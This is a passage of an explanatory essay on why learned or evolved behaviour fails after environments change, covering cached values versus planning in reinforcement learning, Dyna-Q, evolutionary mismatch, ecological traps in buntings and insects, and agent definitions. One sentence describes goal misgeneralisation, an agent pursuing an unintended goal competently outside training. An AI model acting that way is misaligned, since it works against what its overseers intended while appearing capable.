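# Why policies shaped by past outcomes fail when the environment changes

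## What a reinforced policy stores, and how the world can change under it

Reinforcement learning is learning what to do from the rewards that actions bring. The learner, called an agent, may be an animal, a person or a computer program. It tries actions, and those that lead to reward become more likely in future. Psychologists call this Thorndike's law of effect, and *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* treats one large family of current algorithms as a working version of it.

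Natural selection works similarly but more slowly. Variants that did well leave more copies, even if no individual learns anything. Both processes are good at finding behaviour that succeeds, but the behaviour can persist after it stops succeeding. A trait that raised fitness in the environment where it evolved may lower fitness in a later one, which biologists call evolutionary mismatch. A trained agent may likewise keep doing what used to earn reward. The usual explanation is that the process kept the behaviour, or a measure of its past success, but not the reason it worked. Researchers disagree about how much this explains and how to fix the problem.

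### Policies, values and models

In *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) build an agent from a few parts. A *policy* is the rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. It may be a simple lookup table or involve a long search, but it alone determines how the agent behaves. A *reward* is a single number the agent receives after each action, and the agent's task is to collect as much reward as possible over the long run. Since a good outcome may be several steps away, the agent also needs a notion of *value*, the total reward it can expect from its current state onward. For example, a corridor that gives no reward can still have a high value if it leads to a room that does.

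Written out, the value of a state s (the situation the agent is in) is

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where the r's are the rewards from now on, E averages over whatever chance is involved, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey that shares the textbook's title, gives a feel for the size of the effect: with γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that takes 15 steps to reach counts for 0.86 now. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, mentions a reading of γ that bears on changing worlds. One can take 1 − γ as the chance, at each step, that the current episode ends or the environment changes. So the standard formula does make some allowance for change, though a crude one. It marks down everything distant and gives no hint of which rewards or routes are likely to go.

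An agent can estimate the value of its actions in two ways. In model-free methods, it stores a *cached value*, an estimate of how much reward an action has brought, and looks it up when choosing, without working out any consequences. Alternatively, it can learn a *world model*, which predicts the next state and reward after each action, and use it for *online planning*, in which it works out what each action would lead to at the moment of choice and picks the best. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes planning at decision time from background planning, where the model helps to improve the agent's value estimates. An agent that plans only in the background may still act on cached values, so its behaviour after a change depends on how much background planning it has done.

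Looking up a cached value takes almost no computation, whereas a search over all possible sequences of actions grows exponentially with the number of steps ahead. In Jensen's simulations of a small grid world, the planning agent needed less experience than the model-free one to learn a good policy, but far more computing time per episode. The choice between caching and planning also arises well beyond toy mazes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports successful use of world models in agents built on language models.

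### The update rule

The simplest rule for maintaining a cached value is

Q ← Q + α(reward − Q)

Here Q is the cached value of one action in one situation, and the arrow means that the right side replaces the left. The reward is what the action has just brought, so the term in brackets is the error in the old estimate. The step size or learning rate, α, is the fraction of that error the agent corrects. If Q is 10, α is 0.1 and the reward is 0, the new Q is 10 + 0.1 × (0 − 10) = 9.

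The same rule rearranges to (1 − α)Q + α × reward, so each update multiplies the weight of everything earlier by 1 − α. After n updates, the original estimate has a weight of (1 − α)ⁿ. Sutton and Barto recommend a constant α for a *nonstationary environment*, one whose rewards or transitions change over time, and they regard such environments as the most common case in reinforcement learning. Setting α to 1/n on the nth visit instead makes Q the average of every reward so far. That average converges on the right answer if the environment stays the same, but each new reward changes it less than the last, so it adapts more slowly to a change that comes after many visits.

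The rule changes Q only for the action the agent just took. Nothing else the agent sees affects Q.

### A fork with two rooms

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. Left leads through corridor 1 to room A, which pays 10. Right leads through corridor 2 to room B, which pays 6. After plenty of training, a caching agent holds the values 10 for left and 6 for right. A planner has instead learned which corridor each turn leads into, which room each corridor leads to, and what each room pays. Assume for now that both always take the action that looks best, and ignore discounting. Both go left. (The set-up simplifies a maze with four goal boxes that Sutton and Barto use for the same purpose.)

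Now the reward in room A drops to 0. Each agent is placed directly in room A, finds it empty, and is returned to the fork. In a *reward change* like this one, the value of an outcome changes, but actions still lead to the same outcomes. The planner has overwritten its entry for room A, so it computes 0 for left and 6 for right, and goes right on its first attempt. The caching agent never turned left during this visit, so its update rule didn't change its stored values. They are still 10 for left and 6 for right, so it goes left.

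Each empty visit then multiplies the value of left by 0.9, if α is 0.1. The value falls to 9, 8.1, 7.3, 6.6 and 5.9, and after these five visits the agent switches, having given up 30 units of reward. With α at 0.01, it needs 51 visits. A *frozen agent*, one whose weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets) no longer change once it is in use, never switches, because its α is in effect zero. An agent that keeps a plain average takes longer to switch the more often it has been rewarded. It needs 67 empty visits to outweigh 100 rewarded visits to room A, and 667 to outweigh 1,000. Setting α to 1 would remove the delay, since a single empty visit would wipe out the old value, but a single unlucky visit would do the same in a world that had not changed.

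Five visits is also a flattering figure, because it treats the whole trip as one action. Many agents cache a value for each stage and pass news back one stage at a time, by the rule

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where s′ is the state that comes next. The field calls this temporal-difference learning. On the first losing trip only corridor 1 loses value. The value of turning left at the fork begins to fall on the second trip, and with α at 0.1 it takes 14 losing trips, not five, to drop below 6. Longer routes are worse, although methods that pass news back several stages at once do better.

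Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, argue that the difference between a caching agent and a planning one is categorical, not just a matter of speed. An agent that computes values from its model can choose correctly at a distant point once it has learned about a change where it occurred, whereas a model-free agent must in general first travel from the point of choice to the place that changed. In a simulation, Jensen moved the goal of a grid world after 40 episodes and attached a small penalty to its old location. The planner adapted rapidly, as did an agent using the successor representation (a halfway design that stores which states tend to follow which), but the temporal-difference agent had no comparable way to adjust. However, Jensen gave the two flexible agents the new rewards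 directly, so the simulation is evidence of what they can do with correct information, not of how they would get it. Outcome devaluation experiments test for the same difference in animals by making a reward worthless and then checking whether the animal still works for it.

### When the routes change, or the news is good

Restore room A to 10 and swap the corridors' destinations, so that corridor 1 now ends in room B and corridor 2 in room A. This is a *transition change*: actions lead to different outcomes, while each outcome is worth what it was. The best turn is now right. A planner that someone has put down in each corridor, and allowed to walk to the end, corrects two entries in its model and goes right. (One corridor would not be enough. Knowing only about corridor 1, it would think that both turns led to room B.)

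The caching agent goes left and collects 6. Unlike before, it never switches, because its stored value for left sinks from 10 towards 6 but never falls below 6, which is still its stored value for right. The value for right is also out of date, but the agent never turns right and so never corrects it. As a result, it collects 4 less than it could on every trip, even though its learning is switched on and working as designed.

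Experimenters have also tested how people respond to these two kinds of change. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a task in which participants first see two sequences of three stimuli, each followed by a different reward. They then see the sequences again from the second stimulus onwards, after the experimenters have swapped either the rewards or the third stimuli. Finally, they choose between the two starting stimuli. They have not seen these since the change, so a shift in preference cannot come from re-experiencing the whole path. Russek and colleagues classify the psychologist Edward Tolman's classic rat mazes in the same way, counting a reward newly placed in a familiar maze as a change in rewards and a blocked passage as a change in transitions.

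In the last case, the corridors are back as they were and the reward in room B rises to 20. Both agents go left and collect 10, as they expected, so the error term is zero and they learn nothing. The planner has no advantage here, because its entry for room B is still 6 and nothing prompts it to revise that.

Sutton and Barto demonstrate this with a program called Dyna-Q, which learns a model of a maze and rehearses on it between moves. After 3,000 steps they opened a shortcut and left the old route intact. Dyna-Q never switched to the shortcut. It made occasional random moves, but finding the shortcut would have taken a string of them, and the more it planned on its outdated model, the less likely it was to head that way. In a companion maze, they blocked the old route after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one elsewhere. The program wandered for a while without reward, then found the new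 opening. An agent tends to adapt when its usual route gets worse, because it runs into the change, but not when a better route opens somewhere else.

The remedy is exploration, which means sometimes taking actions that do not currently look best. Suppose both agents at the fork turn at random on one trip in ten, which sends them right about one trip in 20. With α at 0.1, the caching agent needs four visits to the improved room B before its value for right exceeds its value for left, which takes about 80 trips on average. A planner that overwrites its entry for room B needs one visit, or about 20 trips. While room B still yields 6, each detour there earns 4 less than going left. Sutton and Barto's fix, a variant called Dyna-Q+, adds a bonus of κ√τ to the simulated reward of any move the agent has not tried for τ steps, where κ is a small constant. The bonus makes long-neglected moves steadily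 more attractive, and this version did find the shortcut. Sutton and Barto doubt, though, that the trade-off between exploring and exploiting what the agent already knows has a solution that is both perfect and practical.

### An action, a value or a goal

Before any of these changes, an observer could not have told the caching agent from the planner, because both went left every time. Training might have stored any of at least three different things that produce this behaviour, and each goes out of date in a different way.

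Training may have stored the *action* itself, a direct link from the fork to "left". Sutton and Barto call this a cached policy. It holds no estimate of payoff that a disappointing visit could prove wrong, although a learning algorithm can still weaken the link after low reward. In people, low reward may not do even that. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* finds evidence that habits grow with repetition alone, and *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* describes a bias towards repeating actions that does not depend directly on past rewards. If that is right, every losing trip to the left makes the next one more likely. Both findings come from fitting computational models to choices, which gives only indirect evidence of what someone has stored. Still, they support the argument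 in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* that researchers should not equate habits with model-free learning, which depends on reward. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* (Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues, 2024) gives the everyday example of a driver who takes the usual turn at a junction despite knowing that construction work has blocked the road.

Training may instead have stored a *value*, the number 10 for going left. The number contains no information about room A or corridor 1, so a change in either the rewards or the routes can make it wrong, and only further trips to the left can correct it. But if the corridors swapped and room B's reward rose to 10 on the same day, the stored value would still be correct, because going left would still yield 10.

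The remaining possibility is a *goal* that the agent still plans for. Murphy describes goal-conditioned policies, which take a target state as an input alongside the current state, and whose reward is 1 exactly when the agent reaches the target. Suppose training fixed "get to room A" as the target and also left the agent with a world model that it keeps up to date. When the corridors swap, this agent turns right and still reaches room A. When room A becomes worthless, it goes there anyway, by the best available route. The only difference from the planner in the fork example is that new experience can update the planner's record of each room's reward, but nothing updates this agent's target. Goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent outside its training conditions but pursues something other than the intended goal, is a failure of this general kind.

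The table shows each agent's first choice after each change. In the first two cases, the agents have visited the altered rooms or corridors but did not walk there from the fork. In the last case, they have not seen the change.

| What the agent relies on | Room A falls to 0 | The corridors swap | Room B rises to 20, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stored action, "go left" | left (wrong) | left (wrong) | left (wrong) |
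| Cached values, 10 and 6 | left (wrong) | left (wrong) | left (wrong) |
| A fixed goal, room A, and a current map | left (wrong) | right (correct) | left (wrong) |
| A current map and current payoffs | right (correct) | right (correct) | left (wrong) |

We can therefore tell a stored goal from a stored action or value after a transition change, but not after a reward change. Telling a stored action from a stored value takes longer, because we have to watch what happens over repeated losing trips.

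A frozen agent could still change its turn at the fork if its policy took recent payoffs as an input and training had taught it to respond to them. Murphy's general scheme separates a policy's parameters, which a learning algorithm changes slowly, from the agent's internal state, which every new observation updates. Freezing stops only the changes to the parameters. *From Crystallized Adaptivity to Fluid Adaptivity in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Schilling, Ritter and Ohl, 2019) calls the slow process crystallized adaptivity and the quick response fluid adaptivity, and points out that in animals the slow process, which includes evolution, produced the quick one. Much of the disagreement is about whether artificial training can do the same, and for changes that it did not include.

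There are four competing views. On the first, learned behaviour only carries out what once worked, so failure after a change is the normal case. On the second, the remedy is planning from a world model, which can turn news about one room into a different choice at the fork. On the third, the remedy is broader training, because an agent that has met many versions of the fork should learn to check which one it is in. On the fourth, no fixed stock of experience will cover every future change, so only an agent that never stops learning can keep up. Experiments can address much of this disagreement. They can test whether practice makes behaviour insensitive to its outcome, whether planning helps when the agent learned its model before the change, and whether trained agents that fail break down or competently pursue the old target. They can also test whether a network can keep learning as fast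 as its world changes without losing its ability to learn (loss of plasticity) or its earlier skills (catastrophic forgetting), and whether agents built on language models notice when a familiar strategy has stopped working.

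## The view that learned behaviour carries out what once worked

The case for this view comes first from evolution. In the 1980s many biologists explained an animal's behaviour by how it raised the animal's fitness (its success in passing on genes, through its own offspring and those of relatives) in its present conditions. One of them, Austin Hughes, thought that explaining present behaviour by past advantages was a weak method. Tooby and Cosmides (1990) replied in *The Past Explains the Present* that only the past can explain it, writing that an individual's psychology "meets the present only as a version of the past".

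Their slogan is that organisms are "adaptation-executers" and not "fitness-maximizers". An adaptation is a trait that natural selection favoured because it helped the organism's ancestors. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, points out that calling something an adaptation therefore makes a claim about past environments. An organism executes an adaptation when the trait's usual trigger produces its usual response, whether or not that response still helps.

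The argument has four steps:

1. Selection works on consequences that have already occurred. Variants whose bearers left more offspring become more common.
2. An organism gets its genes at conception, before it meets the conditions it will live in. Those conditions cannot have shaped its design. If they favour some variants over others, that affects later generations.
3. A mechanism spreads if it led to more offspring in past conditions, whatever it responds to internally. Nothing in the organism has to represent fitness.
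4. Behaviour therefore suits present conditions only as far as they resemble the past ones, in the particular respects on which the mechanism depends.

The argument shows that an organism need not represent fitness, but not that it could not. It is also compatible with goal-seeking, and Tooby and Cosmides accept that some psychological mechanisms use feedback to adjust behaviour until an internally represented state comes about. Warmth could be such a goal. But they hold elsewhere that surely none of our evolved mechanisms represents fitness as a goal, and that probably no computational system could. They also apply the argument to planning. An animal must classify a new situation before it can plan in it, and in their view evolution shaped the categories, so even planning depends on the past.

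### The taste for sugar and fat

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, restated the claim for a general audience in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. Fifty thousand years ago sugar and fat were scarce and vital, and a taste for them steered people towards the food they most needed. In rich countries calories are now so plentiful that they do harm, but the taste remains. Ice cream contains more sugar, fat and salt than any ancestral food. Biologists call it a superstimulus because it triggers a response more strongly than the things the response evolved for. Yudkowsky compares the taste to a Phillips screwdriver, which does not change shape to fit a flat-head screw. The purpose that explains why the screwdriver exists was in its designer's mind and is not part of the tool.

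In *Adaptation Executors*, Yudkowsky and Grognor write that if taste maximised fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful. Human taste does not adjust this way, so it fails what is in effect a test of whether behaviour changes when rewards change.

In Yudkowsky's account, evolution built the taste bud as a sensor wired to the brain's reinforcement circuitry, so eating something sweet makes a person want more food like it. A person who wants chocolate can then plan how to get it, and find another shop if the usual one closes. This person resembles the agent at the fork with a fixed goal and a current map, which can find a new route but can't change its goal. An organism can therefore execute an old adaptation flexibly and intelligently, and the view does not predict that its behaviour will look rigid.

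### Evolutionary mismatch

Such examples need evidence, because one can imagine a past in which almost any bad habit was useful. *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It* (Lloyd, Rao and colleagues, 2024) sets out what that evidence should be. It defines an evolutionary mismatch as the harm that follows when a trait evolves in one environment and then operates in a different one. Researchers who claim a mismatch must name the trait and both environments. They must show how the trait affected its bearers in the ancestral environment, where it may have been adaptive, neutral or even harmful, and then show that it is relatively detrimental in the new one. Detriment usually means lower fitness, though Lloyd and colleagues also count losses of welfare. A well-supported case also identifies the population, how the trait passes between generations, and the mechanism that produces it.

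Mismatch covers more than the persistence of what once worked, because the trait T may have been neutral in the earlier environment E1. For example, birds on remote islands often have no fear of mammals. This may have benefited them by leaving more time for other things, or they may have lost their fear because nothing maintained it. Either way, the birds are in danger once mammals arrive.

The best-documented example that Lloyd and colleagues give concerns aquatic insects, which find water by the polarised light it reflects. Solar panels polarise light more strongly than water does. Horváth and colleagues measured the reflections and gave several species a choice of surfaces. The insects preferred the panels and laid their eggs on them, where the eggs die. Here T is attraction to polarised reflections, E1 is the surface of ponds and streams, and E2 is a landscape with shiny artificial surfaces.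 Because the researchers knew which cue was responsible, they could add white, non-polarising borders to the panels, which reduced the attraction by a factor of between 10 and 26.

Human diet is a much harder case. Lloyd and colleagues discuss atherosclerosis, the hardening of the arteries, which may have been very rare before agriculture. To show that it results from a mismatch, researchers would need to establish which inherited traits interact with which modern foods, and in which populations. The explanation based on sugar and fat is plausible, but it has less evidence behind it than the one about the insects.

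### Ecological traps

In an evolutionary trap, a cue that used to lead animals to a good choice now leads them to a bad one, although a better option is available. If the choice is where to live or breed, biologists call it an ecological trap. Animals commonly choose a habitat by indirect signs of its quality, and *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection* explains that rapid change can break the link between which habitats they prefer and how well they do in them.

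Animals may crowd into poor habitat because stronger rivals have taken the good habitat. This can be mistaken for a trap, even though the animals' preferences are sound. To demonstrate a trap, researchers have to show both that animals prefer the worse habitat when the better one is available and that they do worse in it.

Weldon and Haddad (2005) tested for both in *The effects of patch shape on indigo buntings*. The indigo bunting is a small migratory songbird that nests in shrubby ground and likes the edges of woods. Weldon's thesis, *The effects of patch shape and connectivity on nest site selection* (2004), gives the design in full. The experiment used eight landscapes in a managed pine forest in South Carolina, each with three clearings of 1.375 hectares. Some clearings were rectangles, and others had "wings" that gave them 50% more edge for the same area. Four landscapes, chosen at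 random, had two winged clearings and one rectangle, and the other four had one winged clearing and two rectangles.

Equal numbers of buntings settled in winged and rectangular clearings, so a count alone would not have revealed a preference. Weldon compared the males' ages, because older males can push younger ones off a territory. Older birds made up a significantly larger share of the males in winged clearings. Of the 19 males Weldon had ringed in winged clearings, 53% returned to winged clearings the next year, while 28% of the 18 ringed in rectangular clearings returned to rectangular ones. This difference fell just short of statistical significance.

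Over two summers Weldon found 106 bunting nests. Early in the season, a nest in a rectangle had a 0.976 chance of surviving each day, against 0.942 in a winged clearing. Over a 22-day nesting cycle, this gives success rates of 59% and 27%. Predators, probably mainly snakes, caused most of the failures, and nests close to an edge fared worst. Later in the season, success was lower in rectangles (19%) than in winged clearings (47%), but with only 31 nests the difference was not significant. Over the whole season, females fledged 1.99 young each in rectangles and 1.30 in winged clearings.

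This is good evidence of a trap, with some gaps. The test on fledglings was one-tailed (it looked for a difference only in the predicted direction) and was significant at P = 0.038. Weldon did not ring females or follow the adults' survival beyond the breeding season, and better adult survival could in principle make up for the lost young. The thesis also has little direct evidence about the ancestral environment. Weldon suggests that buntings evolved in short-lived natural clearings that may have held few predators, where the look of the vegetation was a better guide than the fate of last year's nest. That would explain why the older males kept returning to winged clearings despite poor early nesting there. At the fork, an agent with cached values stops turning left after enough losing trips. The buntings showed no such correction, although two summers is a short time to look for one.

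The trap also depended on the species. Brown thrashers, eastern towhees and northern cardinals nested in the same clearings and, as a group, showed no sign of being trapped. Predicting which species a change in the environment will harm therefore requires knowing which cue each one uses. In another possible case, *Density dependent habitat selection in response to habitat loss* reports that young reef fish settle on dead coral, which they would otherwise rarely choose, because adults of their species are there.

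Selection may be slow to free a population from a trap. Mortier and Bonte (2020), in *Trapped by habitat choice*, bred spider mites for ten generations under three regimes that selected on the choice of host plant. The mites' initial preference for cucumber over tomato did not change, even though it had become maladaptive by the end. Learning can be faster, but *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change* notes that an animal has only one chance in its life to respond to some traps. For example, an insect that lays its eggs on a solar panel may not be able to lay again.

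### Change that does no harm

One objection is that all these examples involve harm, while novelty is often harmless or welcome. Cofnas (2016), in *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch*, gives the example of mice in a world without cats. Their mechanisms for escaping cats no longer do what they evolved to do, but the mice are better off. Cofnas criticises Lloyd and colleagues for including harm in the definition of mismatch. He defines it instead as a change in the environment that stops a trait from producing the effect it was selected for, or makes it worse at producing that effect, whether or not this harms the organism.

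Cofnas distinguishes four ways this can happen. The trait may fail to develop, as limbs did in children exposed to thalidomide in the womb. It may develop normally but have no effect, like the pale camouflage of peppered moths after soot darkened the trees. The organism may misread its surroundings, as the insects at the solar panels seem to do. Or it may read them correctly but respond in a way that no longer brings the right result. The last two need different remedies, because better perception would help the insects but not an animal whose response is out of date.

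Morris (2018), in *Stranger in a strange land*, measures mismatch as the gap between an organism's actual environment and the one in which its fitness would be highest, instead of using the ancestral environment as the standard. By this definition, a population could be mismatched even in its ancestral environment.

The objection is correct, and it limits what the executer view can predict. The view implies that inherited behaviour does not automatically adjust when its payoff changes, but not that the payoff will fall. The caching agent's stored value also stayed correct, by luck, when two changes at the fork cancelled out. Predicting harm requires knowing what changed and whether the mechanism depended on it.

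### Evolved flexibility

A more serious objection is that selection can produce organisms that adjust. If a lineage has lived through many environments, selection may have favoured a rule for responding to conditions over any single response. Rago, Kouvaris and colleagues (2019), in *How adaptive plasticity evolves when selected against*, simulated how this could happen. Each simulated organism develops a trait of size

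P = a + bC

where C is a cue from the environment, and a and b are inherited numbers. If b is zero, the organism develops the same trait everywhere. Otherwise it is plastic, meaning that its trait depends on the cue. There were ten environments, each with its own cue, and in each the best trait size was 6 − 2C. An organism with a = 6 and b = −2 would therefore suit all ten. However, plasticity carried a cost in proportion to the size of b, so in any single environment a fixed trait of the right size did better.

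When the environment changed only every 4,000 generations on average, plasticity rose after each change because it helped the population reach the new best size. Selection then removed it because maintaining it lowered fitness, so the population had to adapt afresh every time. When the environment changed every generation, the population evolved the fully plastic rule, even though no individual ever experienced more than one environment. The rule also evolved under slow change if mutations were a hundred times smaller. Rago and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on how much genetic change accumulates in each environment, which they call the population's learning rate by analogy with machine learning. If this rate is high, adaptation to each environment erases what evolved in the previous one. The result held when the simulation allowed only one genetic variant at a time, so it did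 not depend on plastic and fixed lineages competing over many environments.

Rago and colleagues suggest that such organisms could also cope with environments that their lineage has never met, provided the relation between cue and best trait stays the same. This is an inference, because their simulations scored organisms only on the ten environments already encountered. Under that condition, an organism that has evolved 6 − 2C will develop the right trait for a cue it has never received. But if the relation flips, so that the best size is 6 + 2C, the organism will respond to a cue of 2 by developing a trait of size 2 when 10 would be best. A rigid organism stuck at size 4 would be closer to the best size.

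A wartime famine in the Netherlands may have caused a real failure of this type. Lloyd and colleagues describe how food supply in the womb adjusts a child's metabolism, which helps the child if early scarcity predicts later scarcity. But the famine ended after seven months. Children whose mothers were pregnant during it developed a metabolism suited to scarce food, grew up with plenty, and suffered a range of eating and metabolic disorders.

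Other simulations support the idea that evolution can extract a pattern from past environments. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, evolved logic circuits and RNA structures towards changing goals that always combined the same subgoals. The resulting populations adapted quickly to new combinations, but they did so by evolving further, which doesn't help an individual living through the change. Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, investigate when selection favours traits that reflect such deeper regularities and when it favours quick fixes that suit only past environments.

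Perhaps the best candidate for open-ended flexibility is general intelligence, which some researchers regard as an adaptation to novelty. Critics call this a contradiction, because adaptations can evolve only in response to conditions that recur. Cofnas answers that novelty can recur. If the environment keeps changing in ways that disrupt a species' existing traits, disruption is a recurring part of its past, and selection can favour a capacity to deal with it. Whether this happened in human evolution is an empirical question, but the idea is coherent, and it shows that a trait shaped by the past need not be limited to the particular solutions that worked then. The disagreement with Tooby and Cosmides is then about how general a rule selection can store, and how much of the old world must persist for the rule to work.

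### How a mechanism works and why it exists

Another objection is that "executer" and "maximiser" are compatible, because they are answers to different questions. A chess program only executes instructions, but it still makes sense to say that it plays to win. Similarly, executing adaptations could be how organisms work, and maximising expected fitness could be why they work that way.

Tooby and Cosmides draw a similar distinction, which is central to their case. They warn against confusing the evolutionary process with the psychological mechanism, which treats what selection favoured as what the animal is trying to achieve. The difference matters when the environment changes. If a rule change turned a winning chess move into a losing one, a program that searches ahead under the new rules would stop playing it. But the taste for sugar did not fade when extra calories became harmful, so anyone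 who assumes that people try to maximise fitness will wrongly predict what they find delicious.

The objection does expose a weakness in the slogan. Calling an organism an executer predicts very little, because every mechanism executes something, even one that plans. Useful predictions require specifying what triggers the mechanism and what would make it stop. The solar-panel work does this, so it is more convincing than the general argument.

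### How far selection resembles training

Selection and reinforcement learning are most alike in that both assign credit to whatever accompanied success. The likeness is partly mathematical. *Evolutionary Connectionism* reviews work showing that when selection favours two traits together, they evolve so that they tend to vary together, and the opposite happens when it favours one at the other's expense. This is functionally equivalent to a form of reinforcement learning that stores correlations. Cofnas, following the philosopher Ruth Millikan, extends the parallel to function. If an animal repeats a behaviour because it brought a reward, the behaviour's function is to obtain that reward, much as a trait's function is the effect for which it was selected.

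Unlike gradient training, the usual way to train a neural network, natural selection never updates an individual. Predators at the forest edge affect which buntings will exist in future, but they do not alter the inherited preferences of any bunting alive now. Lineages do adapt over time. The ability to digest milk in adulthood evolved at least twice, in Europe and in Africa, after people had begun to keep dairy animals, but selection cannot give that ability to an adult who lacks it. Gradient training repeatedly adjusts the weights of the same network in whatever direction would have improved its results, so an agent that is still training when its world changes can receive a correction that no organism gets from selection.

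The argument assumes that an organism's design was settled before it met its present circumstances. That is true of a frozen agent, whose weights were fixed before it met the conditions in which it now works, but not of an agent still in training. A frozen agent is also less able to adapt than most animals, which keep learning during their lives. It can adjust only through its inputs and internal state.

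Natural selection and training may also store different things. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar and fat, which acts as an internal reward signal and continues to shape what they want. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward comes from outside the network, which may end up with no internal counterpart to it, only a set of responses that used to produce it. The example of sugar and fat is a good guide to trained agents only if they too acquire targets of their own and pursue them competently after doing so stops bringing reward. The evolutionary argument cannot establish whether they do, because it is compatible with an agent storing actions, values or goals.

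## The view that planning from a model of the world copes with change

Supporters of planning agree that cached behaviour goes out of date, but they argue that an agent can learn something more useful from experience. An agent that has learned where its actions lead can reuse that knowledge when payoffs change, as the planner at the fork did. On this view, the agent builds a model of the world from past experience and uses it to work out what to do when it needs to act.

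Animals and people sometimes act on habit even though planning is useful. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) argue that this is because the brain has both a planning system and a caching system, each more accurate in some circumstances.

### Why a brain would do both

Daw and colleagues describe planning as tree search, because the possible futures branch at each choice. Suppose a rat must press a lever and then enter a food magazine, the tray where food arrives. To value a lever press, the tree system chains together its estimates of where each action leads and how likely each end state is to bring reward, while the caching system uses a single stored number.

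Tree search makes better use of limited experience than a cache, in which information about the food has to travel back one stage at a time. But fully searching a wide or deep tree takes too much computation, so a brain has to skip some branches, which makes its answers less accurate. Daw and colleagues call this inaccuracy computational noise and assume that it builds up with each step of the search. A cache has little of this noise because its answers are already stored.

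They propose that, for each action, the brain should use whichever system is less uncertain. Each system holds a probability distribution over the action's true value, which here means the chance that it eventually brings reward. The system's uncertainty is the variance of that distribution, which is different from risk. If a system has established that a lever gives a reward half the time, its estimate of the lever's value has no uncertainty, even though the outcome of each press is unpredictable.

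Practice reduces both systems' uncertainty, but not to zero, because Daw and colleagues assume that the task may change, making old observations less relevant. More uncertainty remains in the cache, which uses data less efficiently. The cache takes control only if this difference is smaller than the planner's computational noise. The table illustrates this with invented numbers, in which each search step adds 0.004 to the planner's variance.

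| Action and training | Planner: limited data | Planner: search noise | Planner: total | Cache: total | In control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever press, early in training | 0.020 | 0.008 | 0.028 | 0.040 | Planner |
| Lever press, after long practice | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.008 | Cache |
| Magazine entry, after long practice | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.008 | Planner |
| Lever press, after long practice with two actions and two rewards | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.016 | Planner |

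Magazine entry is one step from the food, so the planner's search is short and accurate. With two actions and two rewards, the rat has less experience with each, which hurts the cache more than the planner. In simulations by Daw and colleagues, the same system took control in each of these four cases. They also cite lever-press experiments with rats that show a similar pattern.

On this account, a habit is a reasonable response to long practice in a simple, stable task. But the cache takes over under those conditions, which leaves the animal exposed if the task changes. In the model, even a rat that knows the food has become worthless may keep pressing, like the caching agent at the fork. Daw and colleagues predict that unexpected changes in a task should shift control towards planning, because less of the old data remains relevant. That shift would help more with later changes than with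 the first.

In *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2018), Kool, Cushman and Gershman argue that uncertainty cannot be the whole explanation. They review experiments in which people choose between options that lead to states whose payoffs drift over time. People planned more on trials where the experimenters multiplied the rewards by five. Higher stakes don't make either system's predictions more accurate, so the uncertainty rule does not predict this. Kool and colleagues propose that people weigh the extra reward from planning against the mental effort it takes. In an older version of the task, where planning earned no extra reward, higher stakes did not make people plan more.

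In the older version of the task, payoffs changed throughout, yet among 197 participants those who planned more did not earn significantly more. Kool and colleagues argue that this was partly because the planning system could not accurately estimate the current payoffs. In a redesigned task with more informative rewards, the correlation between planning and earnings was 0.55. Planning seems to help in a changing world only when the agent can keep its model reasonably accurate.

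### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit would choose other prices if it knew that its customers had become more sensitive to them. A rock that blocks a pipe would not change shape if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

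Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, but there is ice, so it moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. Now the experimenter moves the cheese, so that it is on the right with probability only 0.1. The two chances trade places, and a mouse that adapts will choose left. It should also choose left if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice gets worse, so that it slips the wrong way three times in four. Moving the cheese is a reward change, and worse ice is a transition change.

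The definition does not require the mouse to plan on the spot, although the example looks like planning. Kenton and colleagues say that the mouse must be aware of the change, and that it could become aware through repeated trials. In their formal version, the experimenter makes the change in every trial, lets the mouse learn from earlier trials, and measures its choice once learning has settled. If the change occurs in only one trial after that, the mouse cannot adapt. Adaptation through relearning therefore counts. A mouse with cached values would pass if it explored enough to correct them, as would a mouse that planned. People can adapt faster because someone can tell them what has changed.

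Kenton and colleagues count the process of training a reinforcement-learning policy as an agent, because training in a different environment would produce a different policy. The frozen policy that results is generally not an agent by their definition. Likewise, a thermostat is an agent only together with its design process. If someone alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat carries on as before, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. The definition is therefore a good test of whether a system adapts, but it doesn't depend on whether the system adapts by planning.

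### What a robust agent must have learned

Two theorems by researchers at Google DeepMind support the stronger claim that any agent able to cope with enough variation must have learned a model of the world, no matter how its designers trained it.

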